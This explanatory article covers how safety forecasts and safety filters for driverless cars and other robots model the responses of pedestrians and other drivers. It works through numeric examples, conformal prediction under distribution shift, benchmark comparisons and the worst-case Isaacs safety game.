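# Modelling other agents' responses in a robot's safety forecasts, and what it costs to compute

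## What a robot's safety forecast computes

A safety forecast is a computed judgement of whether a robot can avoid accidents over a future period, given what it is about to do. Driverless cars, drones and household robots need such forecasts when they share space with people or other machines. Forecasting is hard in shared space because the others react to the robot. A pedestrian may step off the kerb on seeing a car slow down but stay put if it speeds up, so the car's forecast has to include a model of how people will respond to the car. Researchers have built several kinds of model for this, and the amount of computation they need varies enormously.

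The ego robot is the robot whose actions we choose. Other agents are nearby people, vehicles or robots that it does not control. A response is another agent's action, treated as depending on the current situation and on what the ego robot does.

### One car and one pedestrian

Suppose a car is driving down a straight street and a pedestrian is about to cross it. In the simplest version, four numbers describe the situation: the car's position along the street, the car's speed, the pedestrian's position across the street, and the pedestrian's walking speed. Together these numbers are the joint state, written x. It has to cover both parties because the car's position and speed alone aren't enough to predict a collision.

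Describing a car that can steer takes more numbers. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a car model with five numbers, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. Adding a pedestrian who can walk in any direction takes four more, two for position and two for velocity, which brings the total to nine. A second pedestrian brings it to thirteen.

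Time advances in steps, and a rule called the dynamics gives the next joint state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

Here u(t) is the ego robot's action (braking, accelerating, steering), d(t) is what the other agents do during the step, and f computes where everyone ends up. The letter d stands for "disturbance", a term from control engineering. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brought several traditions of safe control into one framework, uses d for wind, motor wear and errors in the model as well as other agents. Using one letter for all of these hides the fact that pedestrians, unlike wind, respond to what the car does.

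*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) makes that dependence explicit by splitting the rule in two. The pedestrian's half takes as inputs the pedestrian's state, the car's state, the car's action and a random term for intentions. In the paper's simulation, if its units are metres and seconds, the pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and also veers away from the car, at 0.5 m/s when the car is one metre away and 0.1 m/s when it is three metres away.

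The designer then defines the failure set, which contains the joint states that must never occur. In the same simulation, these are all the states in which the car and pedestrian are less than 0.8 m apart. A rule based only on distance would count a parked car as failing whenever somebody squeezes past it, so a usable definition for a real street might count contact only while the car is moving.

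### Not in failure, and still unsafe

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s, about 18 mph, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 5 m ahead. The car brakes at 5 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping counts braking above this level as an emergency manoeuvre, according to the engineering standards body IEEE (2022). Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, here 64/10 = 6.4 m. The car has not yet hit the pedestrian, but it cannot stop in time at that rate of braking.

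A forecast has to find the safe set, the joint states from which the ego robot can still avoid failure under the assumed responses, as well as check whether the present state is in the failure set. Mathematically, this is a set of states outside the failure set, from each of which the robot has some action that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the other agents do within the model. Because the same condition holds at the next state, checking one step covers all later steps. Many practical methods find only part of the largest such set. A forecast based on only part of it is conservative, meaning that it classifies some safe actions as unsafe and needlessly reduces the robot's performance.

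Wang and colleagues put a car described by five numbers on a small race track, with braking limited to 1 m/s². The car needs about 12 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, and 1.1 m to stop from its top speed of 1.5 m/s. Their plots show the safe region shrinking inward from the edge of the track as the car goes faster.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 is a real-world example of this. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a nine-year-old who had come out quickly between two stopped vehicles. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's statement, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the moment of contact. Under steady braking, stopping distance is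 proportional to the square of the speed, and (6/17)² is about one eighth, so the car had at least seven eighths of the room it needed. For a moment the joint state, which includes the child, was outside the failure set but also outside the safe set for a car that could only brake.

The car's computer could not have detected this in advance, because the stopped vehicles hid her. Hsu and colleagues handle hidden agents by replacing the true state with an information state, a record of every situation consistent with what the sensors have picked up. The forecast then has to allow for a child who might be there.

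### How a safety filter uses the forecast

In many designs, the forecast feeds a safety filter, a process that runs between the robot's ordinary planner and its motors. The filter checks each proposed action against the forecast and replaces any action that fails. Hsu and colleagues describe three parts of such a filter. The fallback policy is a safety-seeking behaviour that the robot can switch to, such as braking to a halt in its lane. The monitor checks whether the fallback would still succeed after the proposed action. If it would not, the intervention scheme determines what the motors receive.

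Suppose the car is again travelling at 8 m/s, its planner is set to hold that speed, and a pedestrian is standing on a crossing 8.5 m ahead. The safety filter runs every 0.1 seconds, and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², which stops the car in 6.4 m. Holding speed for one step would leave 7.7 m, and a second step would leave 6.9 m, so the monitor passes the action both times. A third step would leave 6.1 m, less than the braking distance, so the filter discards the planner's command and brakes, stopping the car 0.5 m short of the crossing.

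This is enough for all later steps, by induction. The fallback works at the start. At each step after that, if the proposed action passes the check, the fallback will work from the next state. If the action fails the check, the robot follows the fallback, which the previous check already showed to work from the current state. Either way, the robot reaches the next step with a working fallback. Hsu and colleagues prove this as a general theorem that holds for any planner, including a badly trained neural network. The robot may never use the fallback, but it must always have it available. The monitor may reject an action that was fine, but it must never pass one after which the fallback fails.

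The fallback "works" only if it succeeds against every response by other agents that the model includes. In the example above, the pedestrian stood still. If she were walking up the street towards the car at 1.5 m/s, she would cover 2.4 m in the 1.6 seconds the car takes to stop, so the half-metre margin would not be enough.

Interventions also differ in how smooth they feel to a passenger. Switching to the fallback interferes least often, but the motion is jerky when the planner repeatedly steers the robot towards the edge of the safe set. The common alternative makes smoother corrections by computing the action closest to the planned one that still meets the safety condition.

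Some robots lack an obvious fallback. A car can usually brake, but a walking humanoid with one foot in the air cannot simply freeze. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines which of the states a robot passes through during a task allow it to carry out its emergency stop without falling or hitting something. For robots in homes, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that better prediction and runtime filters help to keep a fallback feasible but do not guarantee one when hazards or physical conditions fall outside their assumptions.

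### Guarantees against every response, and guarantees with a probability

A robust guarantee means that the joint state never enters the failure set for any sequence of responses d drawn from a bounded set D. This requires specifying the bounds of D, but not how likely each response is.

For driving, IEEE standard 2846 (amended in 2025) is an attempt to organise that decision. It lists common traffic situations and the quantities a developer must bound in each. For a pedestrian crossing the road, these include speed, rate of change of heading, and reaction time. The bounds should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. National rules sometimes fix a number. German regulation, for example, lets developers assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s².

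How much room the car must leave depends heavily on the top pedestrian speed it assumes. IEEE's 2022 overview lists measured pedestrian speeds from the research literature, and the maxima range from 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory, through 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker at an intersection, to 12.4 m/s for running, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. Our car needs 1.6 seconds to stop, so it has to allow for anyone within 2.9 m of its path if it assumes the walking maximum, 7.4 m if it assumes the jaywalker's, and nearly 20 m if it assumes the running maximum. If it has to allow for nearly 20 m, the car can hardly drive past an occupied pavement. Hsu and colleagues report that worst-case assumptions like these are the predominant approach when several agents are involved, and that they can produce a "freezing robot", which is so cautious that it stops doing its job.

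Under a probabilistic guarantee, the robot instead avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. This requires either a probability distribution over responses or data that can be used in its place. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the period δ covers. If δ is one in a million for each 0.1-second step, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so the guarantee allows up to a 3.6% chance of failure in that hour.

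Conformal prediction is a statistical method that doesn't need a model of the distribution. Engineers predict each pedestrian's path in a set of recordings, measure the largest gap between the predicted and actual paths in each recording, and sort these gaps. With 99 recordings and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest gap as a radius. If a new pedestrian comes from the same population as the recorded ones, they will stay within that radius of their predicted path with at least 90% probability, so the car plans to keep at least that far from every point on the path.

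The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the new pedestrian has to behave like a further draw from the recordings. People who crossed in front of a slow car are poor evidence about people facing a car that accelerates. The method can also spoil its own data, because the car drives differently as soon as its engineers give it a new radius. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. In a car-and-pedestrian simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a radius calibrated on pedestrians who did not react came out at about 0.54 m. Pedestrians who did react then left the tube in nearly every run, where the target allowed one run in ten. Leaving the tube is not the same as being hit, but the guarantee no longer held. The team restored it by assuming a limit on how far a pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's plan, and widening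 the radius to match. The radius settled near 0.78 m and the coverage held. The repaired guarantee is still probabilistic, and it now also depends on the assumed limit.

Hsu and colleagues would accept a probabilistic guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner, where a rare bump does little harm, but are wary of it for cars, because the responses that kill people are often very unlikely under a statistical model. That seems right, but a robust guarantee can also miss those responses, because it covers only what is in D, and a developer who wants the car to make progress will be tempted to keep D small.

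### The time budget

The car keeps moving while its computer calculates a forecast. At 8 m/s it covers 0.8 m in a tenth of a second and 4 m in half a second. The computer therefore has to finish the forecast within one control or planning cycle, typically tens to hundreds of milliseconds, or calculate it before the drive begins.

The Santa Monica crash illustrates how much a small delay in braking can matter. In Waymo's model of the same situation, an attentive human driver hits the child at about 14 mph, compared with 6 mph or less for the car. If both brake at 8 m/s², the modelled driver travels about 2 m further before the brakes take effect, a delay of roughly a quarter of a second.

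Computing beforehand means solving the problem for every joint state and storing the results in a table, often as a safety value function, which gives the largest safety margin the robot can guarantee to maintain from each state onward. On the road, the computer only looks up the answer. The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the limit for general nonlinear systems at six continuous variables, and the steerable car with one free-walking pedestrian has nine. The stored results also depend on the assumptions used to compute them, so a table built for pedestrians who walk is no help with one who runs.

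The alternative is to compute the forecast during the drive, by simulating the fallback forward or by searching for a safe plan from the current state. Wang and colleagues call the result an implicit certificate, because a state counts as safe if the search succeeds and no stored function marks the safe states. The forecast then reflects the current street, but every extra agent, response or step of the horizon (how many time steps ahead the forecast looks) has to be computed within the same fraction of a second. When the search finds no safe plan, the robot can still follow the last plan that passed, as Hsu and colleagues note, and it can do the same when a search runs late. In a well-built filter, a slow forecast therefore reduces performance first, because the car brakes more often than it needs to. It reduces safety only when the other agents do something that the old plan did not allow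 for.

### Four ways to fill in d

Every forecast has to make some assumption about d(t). In the lecture course *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, Leung (2024) sorts safety methods by this assumption: whether they guard against all behaviour or only some of it, and whether the other agents react to the robot.

Ignoring responses takes the least computation. The car predicts the pedestrian's path once and plans around it as though nothing the car did could change it. A designer can instead assume the worst and treat d as the move of an opponent trying to cause the collision. A third option is to assume that the pedestrian is self-interested, with goals such as getting across quickly and unhurt, and look for an equilibrium in which neither party gains by changing only its own behaviour. The designer can also enumerate scenarios by listing a few things the pedestrian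 might want or do, then prepare a plan that branches, as a scenario tree, once the car can tell which of them is true.

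## Why the forecast must include other agents' responses

According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots navigating among people before 2010 used a "predict-then-act" design, which ignores how people respond to the robot. This design fails when people's paths depend on which plan the robot picks.

### Two ways to run the forecast forward

In a predict-then-plan forecast, the computer first predicts the other agents' actions d(0), d(1), d(2), … up to the horizon. It then holds those actions fixed, runs each candidate plan through the dynamics, and rejects any plan that leads into the failure set.

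A forecast with responses replaces the fixed list with a rule, r, which gives the others' next move from the joint state and the robot's last action:

d(t) = r(x(t), u(t−1))

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

The first few steps then run as follows:

x(1) = f(x(0), u(0), d(0))

d(1) = r(x(1), u(0))

x(2) = f(x(1), u(1), d(1))

The robot's first action, u(0), now affects x(2) both by moving the robot and by changing what the other agents do at the next step. The computer therefore cannot work out d(1) before it has picked u(0), and it has to repeat the prediction for every candidate plan. A planner that compares ten plans over ten steps among three people needs 30 one-step predictions if it predicts before planning, and 300 if it models responses. The count of 300 assumes a single response to each situation. If the rule allows several, the number of joint futures also multiplies at each step.

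### A merge in numbers

A robot car joins a road 15 m ahead of another car. The other car is doing 20 m/s (about 45 mph), and the robot enters at 16 m/s and gains 1 m/s each second. If the other driver does not respond, the gap after t seconds is

15 − 4t + t²/2

The gap shrinks until the two speeds match at four seconds, when it is 7 m.

If the other driver starts braking gently, at 1 m/s², after one second, the gap from then on is (t − 1)²/2 larger than it would be without braking. Its smallest value is 9.25 m, at 2.5 seconds. If the driver instead accelerates at 1 m/s² from the start to keep the robot out, the two accelerations cancel, so the gap is 15 − 4t and the cars touch after 3.75 seconds.

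| Time (s) | No response | Brakes after 1 s | Accelerates at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 m | 15 m | 15 m |
| 1 | 11.5 m | 11.5 m | 11 m |
| 2 | 9 m | 9.5 m | 7 m |
| 3 | 7.5 m | 9.5 m | 3 m |
| 4 | 7 m | 11.5 m | contact at 3.75 s |

Suppose the designer requires a gap of at least 9 m. A robot that assumes the driver behind won't respond forecasts a gap of 7 m and gives up the merge, even if the driver would have braked and left enough room. If the required gap is 5 m, the same robot merges, even if the driver will accelerate and hit it. Adjusting the required gap can't fix both errors, because the robot forecasts 7 m whether the driver would brake or accelerate.

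Even mild acceleration by the second driver can cause a collision. If that driver accelerates steadily at a m/s², the smallest gap is 15 − 8/(1 − a) metres, so 0.2 m/s² removes the whole margin above 5 m, and anything over about 0.47 m/s² causes a collision.

Real planners recalculate many times a second, but this helps with only one of the two errors. If a robot has started to merge and the other car speeds up, it can detect this and abandon the merge, provided it still has somewhere to go. But if the robot refused to merge, it gets no evidence that the driver would have braked.

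Responses also take time to change a driver's position. If a driver reacts after τ seconds with constant acceleration a, then at time T they are a(T − τ)²/2 metres from the position predicted without a response. For a driver who brakes at 1 m/s² after a one-second delay, the difference is zero after one second, 0.5 m after two seconds and 4.5 m after four.

### The freezing robot problem

Refusing a workable merge is a mild case of the freezing robot problem, which researchers first described in pedestrian crowds. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) explains that once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

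Uncertainty is one plausible cause of freezing. A standard predictor estimates each person's position with a spread that grows with every step into the future. If a person's walking velocity is uncertain by 0.5 m/s, their position three seconds ahead is uncertain by 1.5 m, and the areas where a few such people might be can cover a whole room. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes how planners that put safety first enlarge the zones around pedestrians until they block every path, and calls freezing an ongoing challenge.

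Many researchers therefore tried to predict individuals more precisely. Trautman argues that this isn't enough, because a robot can freeze even with a perfect prediction of each person's path. For example, two people might walk side by side down a corridor 2.4 m wide, towards a robot 0.6 m wide. They take up the middle 1.4 m, which leaves half a metre on each side. If the robot predicts that they will hold their course, it finds no way through, however exact the prediction. If they both shift 20 cm to one side, it has 70 cm on the other. People make room for each other like this all the time, and Trautman calls it joint collision avoidance. In one of his test runs, a robot whose forecast didn't include cooperation hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

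Trautman's alternative, interacting Gaussian processes, models the robot's path and everyone else's together. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths. The model gives higher probability to joint futures in which the robot and the people avoid each other. The robot takes its own path from this joint prediction, so prediction and planning are a single computation. A second version of the model also allows each person several possible goals, such as the different counters in a cafeteria.

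He tested the models in a university dining hall at peak hours, in 488 runs. The comparison planner, which did not expect cooperation, behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the version with several goals, and twice as often as the basic version. The version with several goals did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre according to the thesis, or nearly 0.8 according to the journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015). A widely used reactive method, the dynamic window approach, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

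This is good evidence that expecting cooperation helps in a crowd willing to cooperate. Trautman's model corrects the needless refusals, but a robot that counts on people making room is still at risk from the driver who accelerates. A designer needs another way to keep the robot from approving unsafe actions.

A robot can have this problem while still moving. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to a driverless car that creeps across an intersection and a robot that joins a stream of pedestrians too quickly. It cites one experiment in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not stop completely until the density reached 0.55.

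### Safety margins that change what they measure

Conformal prediction measures people's behaviour instead of modelling it, but each new safety margin changes how the robot moves, which changes how people respond. Two papers from November 2025 propose different ways to address this feedback loop.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit start with no margin. They record 250 runs, calculate the margin needed for those runs, and move 80% or 90% of the way towards it, then repeat these steps until the margin hardly changes. At that fixed point, the margin required by people's behaviour is exactly the one the robot is already using, so the usual guarantee applies again.

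Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles if the loop is a contraction. This means that if the robot's margin changes by 10 cm, people's response must shift the newly measured margin by less than 10 cm. If people react more strongly, the margin may swing back and forth or diverge.

Tests of the method used 200 simulated runs of vehicles crossing each other's paths. With two vehicles and no margin, 43% of runs ended in a collision. A single calibration on 1,000 recordings eliminated collisions, but the robot reached its goal in only 90.5% of runs because of deadlocks. Its margin was far too wide. The other vehicle left the predicted region 0.3% of the time, when the target was at most 15%. Repeating the calibration raised the success rate to 96.5%, with one collision, and halved the robot's detours. Also retraining the predictor in each round raised the success rate to 97%, with three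 collisions.

With three vehicles, all using margins, the single calibration erred in the opposite direction. Vehicles left their predicted regions 40% of the time, against a target of 10%. Four rounds of recalibration reduced this to 11%, though the success rate was one percentage point lower than with the single calibration. Retraining the predictor as well reduced the time outside the regions to 7%, with a success rate of 97%. Without retraining, the margins began to change again after the fourth round. The researchers call this an unstable fixed point, which means the contraction condition can't have held there. A developer who saw the margins settle after four rounds could easily have thought the calibration was finished.

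The other drawback is that the guarantee only applies once the process has settled. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues wanted every round to be safe, including the first. They start with a margin wide enough for any policy the robot might use, and then add an allowance for the effect of each change before making it. The size of the allowance depends on a number κ, which multiplies two sensitivities: how much the robot's plan changes when its margin changes, and how far a pedestrian's path can shift when the plan changes. The new margin has to satisfy

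new margin = measured margin + κ × |new margin − old margin|

When the margin is shrinking, the solution is

new margin = (measured margin + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ)

For example, if the old margin is 2 m, the measured margin is 0.8 m and κ is 0.3, the new margin is 1.4/1.3, or about 1.08 m. The extra 28 cm covers how pedestrians might change their behaviour because the robot now passes 92 cm closer. The next change is smaller, so it needs a smaller allowance. The formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ below one third.

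In the team's car-and-pedestrian simulation, coverage held throughout when the forecast included the allowance. When the team left it out but still recalibrated every round, pedestrians left the predicted tube in nearly every run of the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the margin had stabilised.

The team also simulated a drone flying among five others. Its margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds, and its score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. They used a κ of 0.6, so the convergence proof does not cover this case, although the margin did settle. None of the methods they compared produced a collision, because the other drones had been trained alongside one another to avoid crashes. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method saves space, but it provides little evidence about whether the method prevents accidents.

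Both repairs assume that people's behaviour changes gradually when the robot's behaviour changes. But a pedestrian deciding whether to wait or cross may switch abruptly when a car is only slightly slower, and the driver in the merge may either brake or close the gap. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) address such abrupt changes more directly in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*. Their predictor takes the car's planned actions as an input, so the pedestrian's predicted movement depends on the plan. They also divide the possible situations into regions and calculate a separate margin for each.

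The method assumes a limit on how much the distribution of prediction errors can shift within a region. If the target is 90% coverage and the shift is at most four percentage points, the margin is the 94th percentile of the recorded errors. In simulated driving among several pedestrians, the car succeeded in more than 99.5% of runs and kept a higher average speed than with the comparison methods.

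The allowed shift has to be smaller than the allowed failure rate, so a strict target requires many small regions, each with its own recordings. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the distribution must shift by less than 0.1 percentage points across each region. Wang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the shift can be sharp where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing, and that accounting for this makes the planning more conservative.

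*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the allowance method to teams of robots that carry loads, fly in formation or track targets together. Teams are easier to handle than pedestrians in one respect, because the engineers who wrote the robots' control software can work out how strongly each robot will react to a change. For pedestrians, they have to estimate the strength of the reaction from data.

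### When simple prediction does just as well

Better models of people don't always make robots perform better. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested this in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, using a self-balancing robot in a lab space of 3.6 by 4.5 m. They compared S-GAN, a neural network trained on recordings of real pedestrians, with the assumption that everybody keeps walking at their current velocity, and kept the rest of the planner the same.

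They ran 20 trials per method with three people walking naturally, ten with one person who walked straight ahead without trying to avoid the robot, and ten with one person who suddenly turned back. The best version of S-GAN, which draws 20 possible futures, was more accurate than constant velocity in all three conditions. Its average error was 0.26 m against 0.39 m with the cooperative walkers, 0.28 m against 0.33 m with the person who ignored the robot, and 0.35 m against 0.46 m with the person who turned back. But they found no statistically significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how long it took to reach its goal.

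Poddar and colleagues suggest that the errors, often close to a metre, were still too large for such a tight space. They also point out that S-GAN predicts the robot's motion along with everyone else's. When the planner departs from that predicted motion, the predictions for the people probably stop being valid too.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about responses. S-GAN uses everyone's past movements but does not take the robot's candidate plan as an input, so it predicts the same human movements for all ten plans the robot considers. The experiment therefore compares a better prediction with a simpler one, and both leave out people's reactions to the plan. The planner also looked only one second ahead, which is too short for most reactions to make much difference. In the merge, the driver who brakes has not begun to respond by then. With 10 or 20 trials per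 condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

Other evidence also supports constant-velocity prediction. Poddar and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did about as well as neural networks on standard pedestrian datasets, where people mostly walk in straight lines. *Winding Through* (Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) combined it with a planner that rewards the robot for making progress in passing people. As a robot and a pedestrian pass each other, the line between them rotates, and the planner favours motions that keep it rotating in the same direction, so the robot commits to one side. The robot kept significantly further from people than it did with the comparison methods, and took about as long to reach its goal.

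That planner handles part of the interaction without predicting it, because a robot that commits to one side early makes it easy for the pedestrian to take the other. Mavrogiannis and colleagues still say that constant-velocity prediction leads to freezing because it cannot represent cooperation. Choosing a side also does not help a robot that needs two people to move apart.

### Driving tests with traffic that reacts

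Driving simulators let researchers test the same planner in traffic that reacts and in traffic that does not. Many researchers use nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. In its non-reactive mode, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In its reactive mode, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, explains that pedestrians and cyclists don't react even in this mode, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

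Switching on these reactions changes some planners' scores considerably. *CaRL* (2025) reports scores out of 100 that combine progress, time to collision, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. Diffusion Planner, a neural network that learned to drive from recordings, scored 90 in non-reactive traffic and 83 in reactive traffic. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored over 92 in both, although it assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity.

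PDM-Closed's results depend on the test traffic, so they are a weaker case for ignoring responses than they seem. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) notes that IDM can make the surrounding vehicles behave unnaturally. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that IDM cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, and argue that such passive traffic can hide planners' weaknesses. In our merge, an IDM car would ignore the robot until the robot was in its lane, and would never speed up to keep the robot out.

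*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars with vehicles controlled by a neural network, which was trained on real traffic and updates their movements ten times a second. These vehicles can change lanes, yield and steer around the tested car. The table gives results for the benchmark's hardest scenes. The success rate is the share of scenes without a major failure, such as a severe collision, leaving the road or making almost no progress.

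| Planner | Score, IDM traffic | Score, learned traffic | Success rate, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 80.9% |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 | 84.2% |
| PlanTF (also learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 79.4% |
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 | 91.5% |

PDM-Closed beats both learned planners in IDM traffic but loses to both in learned traffic. The recorded human driving also scores much better among the learned vehicles, which suggests that those vehicles behave more like the traffic the human drove in. However, PDM-Closed still has a slightly higher success rate than PlanTF, and it still outscores Diffusion Planner, 90.6 to 88.5, in a random selection of ordinary scenes.

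Peng and colleagues show that a constant-velocity planner's lead in hard scenes can depend on traffic that hardly interacts with it. Their results don't isolate the value of modelling responses, because the planners differ in many other ways. The learned planners and the learned traffic also both imitate human driving, so part of the gain may come from that similarity.

Simulated people can also give way too readily. Poddar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in a popular crowd simulator, in which an agent that did not try to avoid anyone was safer than agents that did, because the simulated pedestrians always got out of its way. A developer who relied on that simulator would conclude that the safest robot is one that never gives way.

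On this evidence, a robot gains little from modelling responses when it looks only a second or so ahead, or when it has room to pass whatever the others do. In those situations, a constant-velocity forecast is hard to improve on and takes far less computation, so some planners switch to it. Modelling responses is worth the extra computation when the plan depends on another agent making room or not taking it away. The merge depends on both, so the robot's designer still has to decide whether to plan for a driver who brakes, one who accelerates, or either.

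## Worst-case responses and the two-player safety game

The most cautious forecast assumes that the other driver in the merge will do whatever is worst for the robot, within set limits. This makes the forecast a pursuit-evasion game with two players. The robot tries to stay out of the failure set, and the other player, who controls everyone else, tries to force the robot into it. The game is zero-sum because any safety margin one player gains, the other loses.

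Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, pioneered the theory of these games. As Hsu and colleagues recount, he distinguished games of kind, which one side wins, from games of degree, which have a score. A pursuit is a game of kind if all that matters is whether the pursuer catches the evader, and a game of degree if the score is how close the pursuer gets. Isaacs showed that solving the game of degree also solves the game of kind, because the evader escapes if it can guarantee that the closest distance stays above the capture radius. Safety forecasts use the same method, with the safety margin as the score.

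### The Isaacs recursion

The score needs a margin function, g(x), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. If a robot must stay at least 0.8 m from a pedestrian, g(x) can be the distance between them minus 0.8 m. The margin is then 1.2 m when they are 2 m apart and −0.3 m when they are 0.5 m apart.

The safety value function, V(x), is the smallest margin that will occur from state x onwards if the robot tries to make that number as large as possible and the opponent tries to make it as small as possible. The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next step on, whichever is lower. The next state is f(x, u, d), where u is the robot's action and d is the opponent's response, so the second of these is V(f(x, u, d)). The robot picks u to make it high, and the opponent then picks d to make it low. This gives the discrete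 Isaacs equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

For each action u, the computer finds the response in the bounded set D that leads to the worst next value. It then picks the action with the best worst-case value and compares that value with the present margin. Without this comparison, the robot could hit someone and still score well because it would be a safe distance away afterwards.

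V appears on both sides, so the computer solves the equation backwards in time. With n steps left to play:

V(x, 0) = g(x)

V(x, n) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), n − 1) }

Each pass extends the forecast by one step, and the values never rise. According to Hsu and colleagues, the values usually stop changing after a finite number of passes, and V then covers all future time.

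The values settle at a useful level only if the opponent isn't too strong. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), Leung, Schmerling and colleagues applied the game to a full-size test car that had to swap lanes with a human-driven car beside it. They gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and grip. If the human's car were faster, it could eventually catch the robot from any distance, and the unsafe region might grow without limit. The designer could then guarantee safety only over a finite horizon.

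V provides everything a safety filter needs. The safe set is the set of states where V(x) is at least zero. In each state, the fallback policy takes the action that achieves the maximum. The filter passes a proposed action u if V(f(x, u, d)) is at least zero for every d in D, and otherwise switches to the fallback. No filter with the same guarantee interferes less, because this safe set is the largest possible.

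Researchers have made mistakes about states where V is exactly zero. Hsu and colleagues count them as safe, because their failure set leaves out its own boundary. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) includes the boundary and so counts them as unsafe. It also shows that a canonical paper left out a condition that the standard theorem needs in continuous time. The set of motions the opponent can produce must be convex, meaning that it includes every motion between any two of its members. In the paper's counterexample, the opponent can push at full strength to the left or right but can't hold still, and V is zero at a state from which the robot can always escape. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners needn't worry about this, and a designer who keeps a small buffer above zero avoids the question.

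### Choosing again at each step

Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a path towards a pedestrian. They will pass each other in two time steps, and the robot is too close to stop. Both are on the centre line. In each step, the robot can shift sideways by up to 2 m but must stay within 2 m of the centre, and the pedestrian can shift by up to 1 m. The robot fails if they are less than 0.8 m apart as they pass.

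If the robot fixes both moves in advance and the pedestrian knows the plan, the robot loses. Any plan ends between 2 m left and 2 m right of the centre, and the pedestrian can reach all of those points in two steps. The guaranteed distance is zero, so the margin is −0.8 m.

If the robot can choose again after the first step, it should start by staying in the middle. If the pedestrian moves 1 m right, they can get back only as far as the centre in the second step, so the robot swerves 2 m left and passes 2 m away from them. The worst case is that the pedestrian also waits. The robot then has to pick a side, say the right, and the pedestrian follows by 1 m. This leaves 1 m between them, which is a margin of 0.2 m, so the robot is safe. Swerving immediately would be a mistake, because if the robot goes 2 m right, the pedestrian can step 1 m right and then block either the edge or the centre.

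In the calculation above, the pedestrian sees the robot's move at each step before making their own. If the robot could see the pedestrian's move first, it would always pass with at least 2 m to spare.

| When the robot chooses | Guaranteed distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both moves in advance | 0 m | −0.8 m |
| At each step, before the pedestrian moves | 1 m | 0.2 m |
| At each step, after the pedestrian moves | 2 m | 1.2 m |

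The Isaacs recursion uses the middle row. The robot sees where everyone is at the start of each step but has to commit to an action before it knows how they will respond. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call this an instantaneous informational advantage for the opponent, who still can't react to the robot's later choices. They point out that the opponent doesn't need to know the robot's action in advance. The same assumption also covers wind, because one of the possible gusts is always the worst for the action the robot chose.

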